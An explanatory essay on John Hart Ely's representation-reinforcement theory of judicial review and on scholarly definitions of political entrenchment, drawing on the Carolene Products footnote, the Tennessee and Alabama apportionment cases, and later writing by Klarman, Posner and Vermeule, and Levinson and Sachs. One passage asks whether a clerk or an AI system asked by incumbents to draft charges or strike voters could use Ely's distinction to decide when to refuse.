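# Ordinary policy or entrenchment: the representation-reinforcement test and requests to AI from elected governments

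## What problem was the theory meant to solve?

Representation-reinforcement is a theory about when unelected people may overrule elected officials. The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely (1978) set out its core in *Toward a Representation-Reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* and expanded it two years later in *Democracy and Distrust*. Roughly, he held that an elected majority may choose good policy or bad, but may not block the means by which voters could later replace it or exclude a disfavoured minority from political bargaining. Lawyers call this a process theory because it limits majorities only to keep political decision-making open and fair. Ely wrote it for judges, to answer an old complaint about their power.

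### Judges against legislatures

Judicial review is the power of a court to deny effect to a law because the law conflicts with a constitution. Countries differ in how much of this power they give their courts. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006), which opposes the practice, calls it "strong" where courts can decline to apply a statute that plainly covers the case before them, and can bind later courts to do the same. The statute may remain in the written law, but it no longer has any effect. Some European courts can go further and remove the text altogether.

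The United States has strong judicial review. In 2003, for instance, the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that the state's laws limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated the state constitution. In Britain in the 1960s, by contrast, Parliament debated and voted on abortion, homosexual conduct between consenting adults and the death penalty, and no court could reverse the results.

American federal judges hold office for life, and voters cannot remove them. Friedman (1998) describes the problem this creates in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty, Part One*. If democracy means that government responds to the popular will, it is hard to justify a branch whose members answer to no electorate and yet can overturn popular decisions. The law professor Alexander Bickel named this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in 1962, when American courts had been exercising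 judicial review for some 160 years. He called judicial review "a counter-majoritarian force in our system" and "a deviant institution in the American democracy", and constitutional scholars have argued about the difficulty ever since.

Friedman collects the reasons some scholars doubt that the difficulty describes real courts and legislatures. Students of lobbying and voting rules have argued that legislatures often fail to deliver what majorities want, so a court that strikes down a statute may not be thwarting a majority. The political scientist Robert Dahl found that the Supreme Court's justices never stray for long from the views of the lawmaking majority. Both points make the clash rarer than Bickel's phrase implies, but neither removes it. When a court refuses to apply a law, unelected judges still prevail over elected legislators, and they owe the losing side a reason.

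American judges had also damaged their reputation by striking down labour laws. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. According to Waldron, state and federal courts struck down about 170 labour laws, including this one, between 1880 and 1935. The Supreme Court largely stopped policing economic legislation in 1937, the year President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add justices to it. It was then unclear what, if anything, the justices should police instead.

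### A case about milk

An answer began to emerge in a dispute about tinned milk. In 1923 Congress banned the shipment between states of "filled" milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. Federal prosecutors indicted the Carolene Products Company for shipping "Milnut", a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. The company argued that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce and had taken its property without due process of law. The trial court sided with the company, and the government appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), which allowed the prosecution to go ahead.

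Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the Court, deferred to Congress at almost every step. Committees of both houses had concluded that filled milk was generally harmful as a substitute for whole milk, because it lacked vitamins that children need, and that it made fraud easier, because shoppers could not tell the tins apart. Stone left it to the legislature to decide whether honest labels would have solved the problem. He accepted that Congress had not banned margarine, which also replaces butterfat with vegetable fat, since a legislature may attack one abuse and leave another alone. He wrote that courts should presume that a law on ordinary commerce rests on some "rational basis" and strike it down only if the known facts rule that out. Whether to leave the trade free, restrict it or prohibit it was "at least debatable", so the decision "was for Congress", and a company could lose even if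 it was right about the nutrition.

Stone then attached a footnote, the fourth in his opinion, on where that presumption might weaken. It has three paragraphs.

Stone's opening paragraph dealt with laws that appear on their face to break a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights. A judge has less reason to give the legislature the benefit of the doubt when it does something the text forbids. Ely reports that, according to Stone's former clerk Louis Lusky, Stone added this paragraph to win Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's agreement.

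The middle paragraph, which matters most for Ely's later theory, concerns laws that restrict "those political processes which can ordinarily be expected to bring about repeal". The justices could leave a bad milk law to Congress because its opponents were free to campaign against it. That reason does not apply to a law that takes away the freedom to campaign. Stone cited earlier cases on the right to vote, the spread of information, political organisations and peaceable assembly. Ely calls these processes the channels of political change, meaning all the ways those out of power can replace those in power, from speech and the press to candidacy, the fair counting of votes and removal from office.

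The last paragraph is about prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", which Stone illustrated with religious, national and racial groups. A small group in a democracy normally protects itself by making alliances. If most other people despise its members, nobody will ally with them, and they can keep losing for generations even though they have the right to vote. Stone suggested that judges might need to examine laws aimed at such groups more closely.

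Stone wrote that the Court did not need to consider these questions yet, and only four of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the footnote. The footnote became useful because of a puzzle that grew over the next two decades. *The Birth of an Academic Obsession* (Friedman 2002) describes how lawyers worried about a "double standard", in which the justices now upheld economic laws with little scrutiny but struck down some laws that affected speech and other civil liberties. The federal judge Learned Hand saw no reason to think a legislature less fit to choose between "personal" values than between economic ones. Stone's remark about repeal offers a reply to Hand that does not rank speech above property. A merchant who loses his trade can still ask voters to give it back, but if he loses the right to speak, organise or vote, he no longer has the means to recover that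 right or anything else.

### The Warren Court, and two answers Ely rejected

Under Earl Warren, Chief Justice from 1953 to 1969, the Court began to act on a large scale where Stone had only raised questions. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it ruled against racial segregation in public schools. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) it took up a challenge to malapportionment in the Tennessee legislature, the practice of giving districts with very different populations the same number of seats. It had earlier treated disputes of this kind as outside its business. Two years later it required "one person, one vote" in elections to the federal House of Representatives and to both chambers of every state legislature. The Court also gave political speech and association more protection than any earlier Court had, reversed legislatures' refusals to seat elected members, and ordered states to stop keeping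 minor parties off the ballot.

Judges had overruled elected officials on both districting and school prayer, and public opinion could not supply the justification. Friedman reports that the public broadly welcomed the districting rulings, while politicians, who might lose their seats, did not. The school prayer rulings of 1962 and 1963 were unpopular. In a 1963 Gallup poll, 70 per cent disapproved of the decision that states could not require Bible verses or the Lord's Prayer in public schools, and 24 per cent approved. A defence based on popularity would have supported the districting rulings but not the prayer rulings. It would also have made the judges redundant, since legislatures already exist to do what is popular.

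One defence was that judges should enforce only what the Constitution's text contains, a position Ely called "interpretivism". It is attractive because a judge who applies a written rule is carrying out a decision that others had the authority to make. Ely objected that following the text itself requires judges to look beyond it, because they cannot give effect to some clauses from the words alone. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws" but does not specify which inequalities it covers. The Ninth Amendment refers to rights that the people retain but does not list them.

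The other defence let judges fill the open clauses with values they consider fundamental, drawing on tradition, moral philosophy or social consensus. Ely thought the search for such a source hopeless, because any candidate would turn the Court into a second legislature revising the work of the first. The *Lochner* judges, for example, had been confident that freedom of contract was fundamental. Dorf (2005) warns in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust* that unless some principle constrains how judges read open-ended clauses, nothing stops them from supplanting elected bodies entirely.

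Brest, in *The Substance of Process*, points out that Ely based his theory partly on the inability of courts to discover fundamental values and partly on an account of representative democracy. Readers who trust judges to reason well about values will therefore see less need for the theory. Ely proposed that the Warren Court had mostly been trying to keep the political process "open to those of all viewpoints on an equal basis", rather than trying to discover fundamental values. On that reading, a judge who reopens a blocked election is helping the majority to rule, so Bickel's complaint is much weaker.

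### A tax rise and three ways to stay in power

Ordinary policy is a decision that a later majority can debate, vote against and reverse through open channels. For example, if a governing party raises income tax, people who object can say so, organise, and vote for a party that promises to cut it. If enough of them do, the tax comes down.

A tax can be ordinary policy even if it is bad or large. In a passage Ely quotes from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that in imposing a tax "the legislature acts upon its constituents", and he thought this was generally enough to keep taxes from becoming oppressive. The people who pay can vote against the legislators who imposed the tax. Dorf observes that even ambitious versions of judicial review leave elected officials to decide the size and distribution of taxes and whether to go to war. Ordinary policy can therefore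 ruin or kill people, and how much harm a measure does is a separate question from whether voters can still undo it.

Entrenchment means making officeholders harder to remove, or their decisions harder to reverse, than the normal rules of political competition would allow. Scholars disagree about exactly what the term covers, but three cases are fairly central to it.

Suppose the same party, facing protests over the tax, prosecutes the organisers for sedition. People who have already lost money to the tax now also lose the chance to hear the argument for repeal. Ely reads the Constitution's narrow definition of treason as partly a guard against this, because people in power can disable their critics by charging them with treason for disagreeing.

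Or suppose the party leaves the critics alone and strikes the hardest-hit taxpayers from the electoral roll. Cutting their pensions might hurt them more, but they could then still vote against the party. In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely* (2022), Doerfler and Moyn, who reject Ely's faith in judges, use the example of a society that bars women from voting. All of that society's decisions, sensible or unjust, are less democratic than they would be if women could vote.

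A party can also let everyone speak and vote but make the vote useless, by postponing the election with no new date or refusing to seat the winners. Voters then lose the ordinary remedy that Ely describes: if most of them feel that their representatives treat them unreasonably, they "can turn them out of office". A government that abolishes a ministry or reorganises the hospitals leaves that remedy in place. The changes may be disruptive and expensive to reverse, but voters can still remove the people who ordered them.

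A measure's name does not settle whether it is ordinary policy or entrenchment. In the *Carolene Products* footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court listed *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936) among its examples of restraints on information. That case concerned a Louisiana tax on the advertising revenue of the state's larger newspapers. Unlike a general income tax, a tax aimed at newspapers can weaken the people who would criticize it.

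Ely drew the line between ordinary policy and entrenchment for judges, who usually get involved late. Before a sedition case reaches court, an official has drafted the charge and a police officer has made the arrest, and before a voter can sue over a missing name, a clerk has deleted it. Each of them acted at the wish of an incumbent, a person or party now holding elected office, and each could have refused. Incumbents can now make some of the same requests to an AI system, especially to draft documents and sort lists. A clerk who refuses to process any policy he finds harsh overrules the voters with even less authority than a judge has, but one who never refuses will delete the names. The problem is whether the clerk, or the AI system, can use Ely's line to decide when to refuse.

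## How does Ely's test tell policy from blocking political change?

Ely's test rests on four claims. Elected representatives should decide which values a society pursues. The process of choosing them and holding them to account can break down in ways an observer can identify. Officeholders are the last people who should judge whether it has broken down. Someone outside electoral politics should therefore repair the process and leave the policies alone. Ely argued for all four in his 1978 article and again in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), where he made an important change to one definition.

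### The argument for an outside referee

Ely went through the text of the U.S. Constitution to show that Americans leave values to elected politicians. Most of the original document sets out who holds which powers and how officials are chosen. Five of the eleven amendments adopted between 1913 and the time he wrote extended the right to vote, including to women and eighteen-year-olds. He found few attempts to protect a particular value from political change, and the conspicuous ones had failed. The original text protected slavery, which took a civil war to end. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited alcohol and was repealed after fourteen years. Ely admitted exceptions, such as the free exercise of religion, and claimed only that the document is "overwhelmingly" concerned with process.

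This part of the argument applies poorly outside the United States. Ely himself quotes a comparison with the West German constitution, which protects particular values and community interests as well as procedures. But his more general point does not depend on the American text: if voters can remove the people who make policy, policy is for those people to make.

A bad result is therefore not evidence of a broken process. Ely wrote that a government is not malfunctioning merely because it produces outcomes "with which we disagree, however strongly". He also called claims that the people would reject a policy if they understood it "little more than self-deluding projections". He applied this principle to his own politics. Matsui, in *John Hart Ely as a Constitutional Theorist*, recalls that Ely, his doctoral supervisor, was a political liberal who would have supported legal abortion as a legislator.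 Ely still attacked *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court struck down Texas's abortion ban, because he thought judges had no authority to make that choice.

Ely's claim about officeholders concerns their interests and does not require them to be wicked or ignorant. A legislator who owes his seat to an unfair map has to vote on whether to redraw it. Ely called elected representatives "the last persons we should trust" to identify a malfunction. His own list of amendments counts against a strong version of this claim, because Congress proposed and the states ratified all five that extended the vote. Elected officials do sometimes open the process to new people. The claim still supports a presumption that officials' word deserves little weight when they vouch for the fairness of rules that keep them in office.

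Ely's outsider was the federal judge with life tenure. Ely relied more on the judge's position than on legal expertise, since full-time politicians know at least as much about how elections allocate power, and most legislators were lawyers anyway. Judges need worry about staying in office "only very obliquely", so they can assess a complaint about the process without assessing their own prospects. The same distance leaves them with no special knowledge of what the public values. Ely's argument therefore gives an outsider authority over the process but not over tax rates, even if the outsider's opinions on tax are sensible. Doerfler and Moyn deny that judges are better than legislators at assessing the process, which is a question about the judges' record.

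### Blocked channels and prejudice

Ely described two malfunctions. In one, the people in power are "choking off the channels of political change" to stay in power and keep their opponents out. In the other, everybody can speak and vote, but a majority uses its power to treat some minority systematically worse.

Blocked channels of political change matter most for entrenchment because even one blockage makes those in office harder to remove, which protects everything else they do. Prejudice can do terrible harm without having that effect.

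Ely later narrowed his definition of the prejudice malfunction. In 1978 he wrote of a majority "systematically advantaging itself at the expense of one or more minorities" whose support it does not need. Read literally, that covers a good deal of normal politics. It would seem to include a farm subsidy that a coalition of rural legislators votes itself at the cities' expense, or a steep tax on a few thousand rich people. The 1980 version, which Matsui quotes, requires that representatives act "out of simple hostility or a prejudiced refusal to recognize commonalities of interest". Under that version, a group that keeps losing votes has a complaint only if it can show that it loses because of such hostility or prejudice.

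To explain how a judge could detect that, Ely drew on an old idea called virtual representation, which holds that people without political power are fairly safe if the powerful must live under the same rules. British politicians had used it to defend taxing the American colonies, pointing out that Manchester also paid taxes without electing anyone to Parliament. Daniel Dulany of Maryland replied that a tax on Manchester would also fall on voters elsewhere in Britain, who would object if it were harsh, whereas a tax on America might make life easier for those voters.

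Ely found the same reasoning in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Maryland had taxed the operations of banks it had not chartered, chiefly the Bank of the United States, and the Supreme Court struck the tax down. Chief Justice Marshall said, however, that Maryland could tax the bank's land if it taxed other land in the state the same way. Either tax could have ruined the bank if it was high enough. But Maryland's landowners would not let their legislature tax all land to ruin, while hardly anyone in the legislature had a reason to protect an out-of-state bank. When a law burdens a minority, it is therefore useful to ask whether the majority would accept the same burden.

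The prejudice malfunction also covers some exclusions that a check on the channels of political change would miss. Karlan (2005), in *John Hart Ely and the Problem of Gerrymandering*, criticizes Ely for treating the structure of elections and the treatment of minorities as separate subjects. Her main example is *White v. Regester* (1973). Texas had drawn a legislative map that gave votes equal weight by population, and nobody in Dallas or San Antonio had lost the vote. But the map used large districts in those cities that each elected several members, and Black and Mexican-American voters there had less opportunity than white voters to elect candidates of their choice. The Supreme Court struck down these districts, and smaller single-member districts replaced them.

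The two malfunctions call for different remedies. A judge can reopen a blocked channel and let the next election settle the policy. When the problem is prejudice, as Karlan notes, the judge strikes down the offending law itself, which comes much closer to overruling a policy choice. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, observes that harm to the "outs" can be measured at the ballot box, whereas a finding of prejudice depends on a theory of what legislators were thinking. For recognizing entrenchment, the question of whether a channel is blocked is more relevant than the question of prejudice, and easier to answer.

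### What a government must justify

In the filled-milk case, the company had to show that Congress had no rational basis for its ban. Ely reversed the burden for laws that restrict participation. In a passage that McLoughlin quotes, he assumed that a government may not restrict participation without "what the Court is prepared to agree is a very good reason". The government has to give the reason, and someone outside the government has to agree that it is good. Ely conceded that the fact of living in a democracy does not tell a judge which reasons are good enough. He started from a strong presumption in favour of access and free political communication, and expected a judge in a hard case to be "substantially on his or her own".

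Ely read the First Amendment's protections of speech, press, assembly and petition as meant chiefly to keep policy debate open and informed, and to check a government that exceeds its powers. He did not limit the protection to political speech, but his theory is most useful there. His book discusses political speech first, with particular attention to overbroad laws, which forbid speech the government must allow along with speech it may punish. A government that bans incitement to riot can justify the ban by the riot it might cause, but one that bans criticism of ministers can cite only the criticism itself, which the ministers being criticized have judged harmful.

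Ely called denial of the vote "the quintessential stoppage". People without the vote cannot vote against the rule that excludes them, and legislators who won under the existing electorate have little reason to change it. Every country excludes some people, such as small children, so it must be possible to justify some exclusions. But the justification has to concern something other than how the excluded people would vote. McLoughlin reports that near the end of his life Ely returned to the disenfranchisement of people with past felony convictions, a rule that many voters regard as ordinary criminal policy but that also alters the electorate.

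*Equal apportionment.* Legislators can make most votes worthless without taking anyone's vote away. *The Return of John Hart Ely* (2016) gives a hypothetical in which the writer makes his living room, his kitchen and the rest of Illinois three separate districts, so that he outvotes everyone else by two seats to one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) set the "one person, one vote" rule for state legislatures, which requires districts as nearly equal in population as practicable. A state must justify any departure from equality. It may depart somewhat for a rational policy, such as giving towns and counties some voice as units, but not for history, economic interests or land area alone. Redrawing districts less than once a decade also invites suspicion.

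Ely was lukewarm about the principle behind this rule but keen on its practicality, writing that "administrability is its long suit". As Karlan explains, he thought a subtler standard would force judges to investigate who held power in each state and give them more room to impose their own preferences. But because the rule is simple, a party can evade it by gerrymandering, drawing districts of exactly equal population that still waste its opponents' votes. Ely spent some of his last articles on this problem.

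*Access to the ballot.* Voters cannot choose a candidate who is kept off the ballot, or keep one whom the legislature refuses to seat. Ely thought both practices interfere directly with the public's right to choose its representatives. States have a legitimate reason to limit the ballot, since one with four hundred names would be hard for voters to use. Requiring candidates to collect enough signatures addresses that concern. But the Illinois law in *MacDougall v. Green* (1948) also required a minimum number of signatures from each of at least 50 of the state's 102 counties, which made it hard for a party whose supporters lived mostly in one city to qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Under Ely's presumption, Illinois would have had to defend the county requirement separately, because the wish for a short ballot does not explain it.

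Legislators need an even stronger justification for refusing to seat an election winner, because they already know the result and are choosing their own colleagues in place of the voters.

*Open and accountable lawmaking.* Ely argued that elections mean little "if we don't know what our representatives are up to". He wanted legislators to decide in public view. He also wanted them to settle basic policy themselves, so he hoped to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which bars a legislature from giving officials the power to make law without doing so. Legislators need not show a very good reason for their policy, but they must choose it themselves and let voters see that they did. If a court finds that they haven't, it sends the matter back to them.

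McLoughlin objects that at this point Ely moved from removing blockages to perfecting the democratic process, a project with no natural end. McLoughlin is right about vague statutes if the aim is to identify entrenchment, because voters who dislike such a statute can still remove the legislators who passed it. Ely himself blamed Congress more for cowardice than for self-interest in passing them. Secrecy is different because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. The presumption against the government should be strongest for speech, votes, seats and ballots, and much weaker for complaints that legislators deliberated badly.

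### The comparison with antitrust law

Governments deal with private markets in at least two ways. A regulator may decide that electricity costs too much and set a lower price. An antitrust authority investigates whether bakers have agreed to fix the price of bread or shut out a rival, not whether the price is fair. It does not act when bread is expensive because wheat is scarce. If the bakers have formed a cartel, the authority breaks it up and leaves the new price to competition, even if that price turns out to be no lower.

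Ely wanted judges to oversee politics as antitrust law oversees markets, intervening only when the "political market" is malfunctioning. In his 1980 book he changed this to "systemically malfunctioning", which suggests that a single incident would not justify intervention. He also compared judges to referees, who step in when a team gains an unfair advantage, not "because the 'wrong' team has scored".

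Under Ely's antitrust comparison, a judge may not infer from a cruel or foolish law that political change is blocked, just as an antitrust lawyer may not infer a cartel from a high price. A law's popularity doesn't show that political change is open, either. Just as a cartel can sell good bread, a government with sound policies and wide support can still shut out its rivals.

It also leaves room for some restrictions on political activity. Antitrust law limits what firms may do to keep a market competitive, and McLoughlin notes that the analogy might similarly permit rules on political debate that increase competition between parties. This inference is risky because incumbents will claim that almost any restriction increases competition. McLoughlin responds that antitrust lawyers usually work from objective signs of market failure, and he thinks Ely's approach is most defensible where a judge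 can likewise point to a measurable burden on representation.

The analogy is weakest on what counts as a healthy market. An economist can describe competition between bakers without saying which bread people should eat. The main dispute about Ely's theory is whether anyone can describe a fair political process without relying on contested values.

### Tennessee and Alabama

The best measurements come from malapportionment. Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to redistribute its seats every ten years according to the number of qualified voters in each county. Legislators did so each decade from 1871 to 1901, then stopped. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, every proposal to reapportion failed over the next sixty years, while the number of eligible voters rose from 487,380 to 2,092,891 and people moved between counties. The incumbents could keep their advantage without passing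 any law.

Justice Tom Clark described the effect in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr*. Districts with 37 per cent of Tennessee's voters elected 20 of its 33 senators, and districts with 40 per cent elected 63 of the 99 House members. In both chambers, a vote in the favoured districts carried about 2.6 times the weight of a vote elsewhere. A candidate needs only a majority within a district, so just over half of that 37 per cent, or about 19 per cent of the state's voters, could in principle have chosen the 20 senators. With equal districts, electing a majority of the Senate would take at least about 26 per cent.

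Suppose the other voters had organised to change this, and every underrepresented district had elected a senator and a representative pledged to equal districts. With the votes of 63 per cent of the electorate in the Senate races and 60 per cent in the House races, the reformers would have won 13 Senate seats and 36 House seats. A majority required 17 in the Senate and 50 in the House, so their bill would have failed unless four senators and fourteen representatives from favoured districts had voted to weaken their own constituencies.

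Tennessee's citizens could not put a law to a direct vote, because the state had no initiative or referendum. According to the Tarlton Law Library's *Voting Rights*, Clark concluded that the courts offered the only effective remedy. The plaintiffs added that the legislature's composition made it difficult or impossible to amend the state constitution. A lower federal court had agreed that Tennessee's legislators were plainly violating that constitution, but had dismissed the case because it thought judges could not correct the violation. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear the complaint, though it did not yet say how equal the districts had to be.

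Alabama's case supplied the standard two years later, on more extreme facts. Its legislature, with 35 senators and 106 representatives, still distributed seats according to the 1900 census, although the state's population had grown from about 1.8 million to 3.2 million, almost entirely in urban counties. According to headnotes to the decision in an Alaska Legislature file, Senate districts ranged from 15,417 to 634,864 people, and each House member represented between 6,731 and 104,767. The largest Senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest and only one senator, though its population warranted nearly seven. According to a summary by Casebriefs, a study site for law students, one quarter of Alabamians lived in districts that elected a majority of each chamber.

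Alabama's voters had also looked for another remedy. The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case pointed out that the legislature had ignored its duty to reapportion since 1911 and would also decide how to distribute the seats at any constitutional convention. The state's highest court had acknowledged the breach but declined to interfere.

The Alabama legislature's response is the best evidence for Ely's claim about officeholders. In July 1962, with a federal court threatening to act, it finally adopted two reapportionment plans, neither of which would take effect until 1966. Under one of them, the smallest Senate district would have had 31,715 people, roughly double the previous minimum, while the largest would have stayed at 634,864.

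The federal trial court rejected both plans as permanent solutions. It combined the better parts of each into a temporary map for the 1962 election, so that a somewhat fairer legislature could then redraw the districts. The judges gave no instructions about roads, schools or taxes. The Supreme Court affirmed their decision in 1964.

Karlan reports that Ely, who had been Chief Justice Warren's law clerk, recalled that Warren used to say *Brown v. Board of Education* would have been unnecessary if *Reynolds* had come first. That seems too hopeful. Equal districts do nothing for people whom officials keep from voting at all, as Southern officials did to many Black citizens. An observer who finds one channel of political change open therefore still has to check the others.

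Colorado is a harder case. In 1962 its voters approved a plan under which counties with about a third of the population would elect a majority of the state senate, and they rejected an alternative based largely on population. A lower court upheld the plan because the electorate had chosen it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly* (1964), holding that seats in both chambers must be apportioned by population. Ely's argument supports this result less well than it supports *Reynolds*, because Colorado's voters had made the choice in a statewide ballot where each vote counted equally, and they could have reversed it in another. A firm numerical rule is easy to apply, but it sometimes invalidates an arrangement that incumbents did not impose and voters could have changed.

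### The test as a list of questions

McLoughlin records that Ely told critics the value of his book was "principally in defining the appropriate set of questions". Ely never wrote these questions as a checklist, but his argument implies an order for them, and they can be asked about any government act, including a refusal to act.

1. Does the act affect a channel of political change? The channels are political speech and organisation, the vote, the weight of each vote, access to the ballot and to a seat once won, and the public's ability to see what legislators decide. If it affects none of them, go straight to question 5.

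2. Do the people who chose the act, or their party, become harder to remove because of it? If they do, disregard their own assurances that it is fair. If nobody in office gains, entrenchment is less likely, but a restriction on participation still needs a good reason.

3. Could the people who bear the burden reverse the act through the channels that remain open? Count the votes and seats they would need, as with Tennessee, and check whether they have a direct vote or some other route around the legislature. The harder the act is to reverse, the better the government's reason has to be.

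4. Is there a very good reason for the restriction, one that would persuade somebody with no stake in the next election? A reason fails if it comes down to how people would vote or what they would say about the government. It also fails to cover any part of the restriction that it does not explain, like the Illinois county rule.

5. Does the act single out a minority from hostility or prejudice? Ask whether the majority would accept the same burden for itself. A group that has simply lost a vote does not meet this condition.

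6. What is the smallest repair? If the act failed at question 4, reopen the channel and leave the government's other policies in place. If it failed at question 5, remove the unequal burden and leave officials free to impose a general one. If it failed at neither, it is ordinary policy, and people who think it disastrous can campaign against it at the next election.

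## What exactly counts as entrenchment?

Ely's test depends on whether a measure makes the people who adopted it harder to remove. Almost any successful policy does that, because voters tend to keep governments whose policies they like. Ely worked mostly from examples, such as censorship and denial of the vote, and left later scholars to ask what baseline to use when judging whether removal has become harder. Levinson and Sachs (2015) review the answers in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* and observe that people discuss entrenchment more often than they define it. Six cases help to compare the definitions.

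- **Poll taxes.** In the early and middle twentieth century, Southern states charged people a fee to vote. The conservative faction that ran the Democratic Party there used the fee to keep Black and poor white voters from the polls.
- **A bicycle ban.** Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban.
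- **Social Security**, the American public pension programme.
- **Wisconsin's union law.** In 2011 a Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public employees, whose unions mostly supported Democrats.
- **The Naturalization Act of 1798.** Congress, under the Federalist Party, raised the period an immigrant had to wait for citizenship from five years to fourteen.
- **An independent central bank**, whose officials set monetary policy without taking orders from politicians.

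A useful definition of entrenchment has to include the poll tax and exclude public pensions and central banks, because one that treats those as attacks on democracy is too broad to guide anybody. The other three cases are open to argument, and a definition should at least make clear what is in dispute.

### Harder than what?

A law can last for centuries without being entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, survive because nearly everybody still wants them. Levinson and Sachs therefore count a policy or a politician as entrenched only if something stops the political system from responding when voters change their minds. They find two standards of comparison in the literature.

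A law is entrenched by one standard if most people now want to repeal it but cannot. It is entrenched by a second standard if repealing it is harder than passing it was. If 51 legislators out of 100 can pass a bicycle ban and it takes 67 to repeal it, the ban is entrenched by both standards. The U.S. Constitution is entrenched by the first, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But it may not be entrenched by the second, because its framers also needed unusually broad agreement to adopt it.

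The creation standard gives an odd result for officeholders. Under it, an unpopular legislator whom nobody can dislodge is not entrenched if she had to beat a predecessor with the same advantages. Her constituents still cannot remove her, however safe her predecessor was, so the majority standard is a better test of whether voters can remove officeholders.

It has a serious problem of its own, because American government frustrates majorities all the time. Levinson and Sachs cite a 2012 finding by the political scientist Martin Gilens that a policy change supported by three-quarters of Americans has only a 39 per cent chance of becoming law. If frustrating a majority were enough, a large part of American law would count as entrenched.

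### Majorities and competition

The legal historian Michael Klarman took majority rule as his standard in *Majoritarian Judicial Review* (1997). As Levinson and Sachs explain, he separated two problems. The first is that officeholders sometimes defy their own voters. Legislators rarely support term limits, for example, so in most American jurisdictions voters could get them only by initiative or referendum, even where large majorities favoured them. The second is that officeholders and their voters sometimes agree, at the expense of a later majority. Klarman objected to this "cross-temporal" entrenchment as "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves".

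Nearly every law affects later majorities, so Klarman needed to keep his objection from covering all of them. In a passage that Posner and Vermeule quote, he distinguished a majority that governs the present, and unavoidably affects the future, from one that seeks control over the future that it doesn't need for governing the present. The bicycle ban governs the present because it keeps bicycles out of the park now. The majority that passed it doesn't want to repeal it, so the two-thirds clause has no effect until that majority is replaced.

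Klarman's distinction works well for the poll tax and the bicycle ban. It is less helpful for Wisconsin's restrictions on collective bargaining, because they do change how the state pays and manages its workers now. An observer would still have to decide whether this change was the reason for the law.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes focused more on parties than on majorities. *Politics as Markets* (1998) describes how dominant parties "lock up political institutions to forestall competition". It extends Ely's comparison of judges to antitrust authorities. McLoughlin quotes their complaint that Ely attended mainly to individual rights and minority interests, and less to "the struggle for the monopoly capture of state institutions". In Texas, one of their examples, white conservatives excluded Black voters to keep control of the Democratic Party, and through it the state. They also criticised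 bans on fusion candidacies, in which two parties nominate the same person, because the bans protect the two main parties from smaller ones. An observer who checked only whether the government had gained on the main opposition would miss this, since both benefit.

Elections can become competitive again while some people are still barred from voting. Levinson and Sachs imagine that Republicans in Ohio pass a wealth requirement for voting. Democrats lose badly at first, then move their platform toward the richer people who can still vote, and after a few elections the two parties are competitive again. Incumbents lose and leave office as they should, yet poor people still cannot vote and neither party needs to offer them anything. Competition is therefore a poor test of entrenchment unless the observer also asks who may take part. Bagg's *The Power of the Multitude* treats competitive elections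 and universal suffrage as separate and indispensable protections against elites who would entrench themselves.

### Binding the next legislature

American courts have long held that one legislature may not bind its successors. In 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" Canfield as the county seat. Posner and Vermeule think the rule should be abandoned. They define entrenchment as a statute or internal rule that binds later legislative action of the same form, and they set aside the rigging of elections. This is formal entrenchment, because the obstacle is a legal rule.

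Such a statute needs careful drafting. If the two-thirds clause protects only the bicycle ban, a later legislature can repeal the clause, and then the ban, by simple majority. A second clause protecting the first would have the same weakness, as would any clause added to protect the second. Posner and Vermeule solve this with a single clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the clause itself.

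They give several reasons why a decent legislature might want this power. Lenders may charge a government less if a later majority cannot easily repudiate the debt. Members of Congress may all agree that some military bases should close, but each expects to give in when voters protest the closing of the local one, so they all gain by binding themselves beforehand. Legislatures already shorten the life of a statute by giving it an expiry date, and nobody objects. These reasons are a good answer to Klarman's distinction, because a cheaper loan benefits the present majority, which can get it only by binding later majorities.

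In their best-known argument, Posner and Vermeule imagine that the legislature tears up the park's smooth concrete paths and lays gravel instead of adding a two-thirds clause. A later majority wants bicycles back but will not pay to repave. Posner and Vermeule ask why the law should allow the gravel and forbid the clause, when both make it harder for the later majority to get what it wants.

The later majority can still have bicycles, though, if it decides they are worth the price of concrete. Under the two-thirds clause, just over a third of the legislators can refuse, however much the majority is willing to pay. This difference shrinks as the cost grows, because a large enough penalty works almost like a veto. Levinson and Sachs quote Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes, who point out that a party opposed to taxes could sign contracts promising compensation for any future tax increase.

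A British case counts against the ban on binding successors. In 1694 Parliament limited its own terms to three years and tried to protect the limit from repeal. The Septennial Act of 1716 overturned the limit and extended members' terms to seven years. If the 1694 Parliament had bound its successor, voters could have removed the later Parliament's members sooner. A formal obstacle to change can therefore protect voters' ability to replace a government, and removing it can help incumbents.

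### Policies that change who wins

Even where the law forbids rigged elections and unrepealable statutes, a governing party that expects to lose can pass ordinary policies that strengthen its allies, weaken its opponents, change who lives and votes in the country, or move decisions to a body its allies control. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. Levinson (2011) had already written in *Parchment and Politics* that a formal barrier is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it. Functional entrenchment is the hardest part of the subject because the policies may be good.

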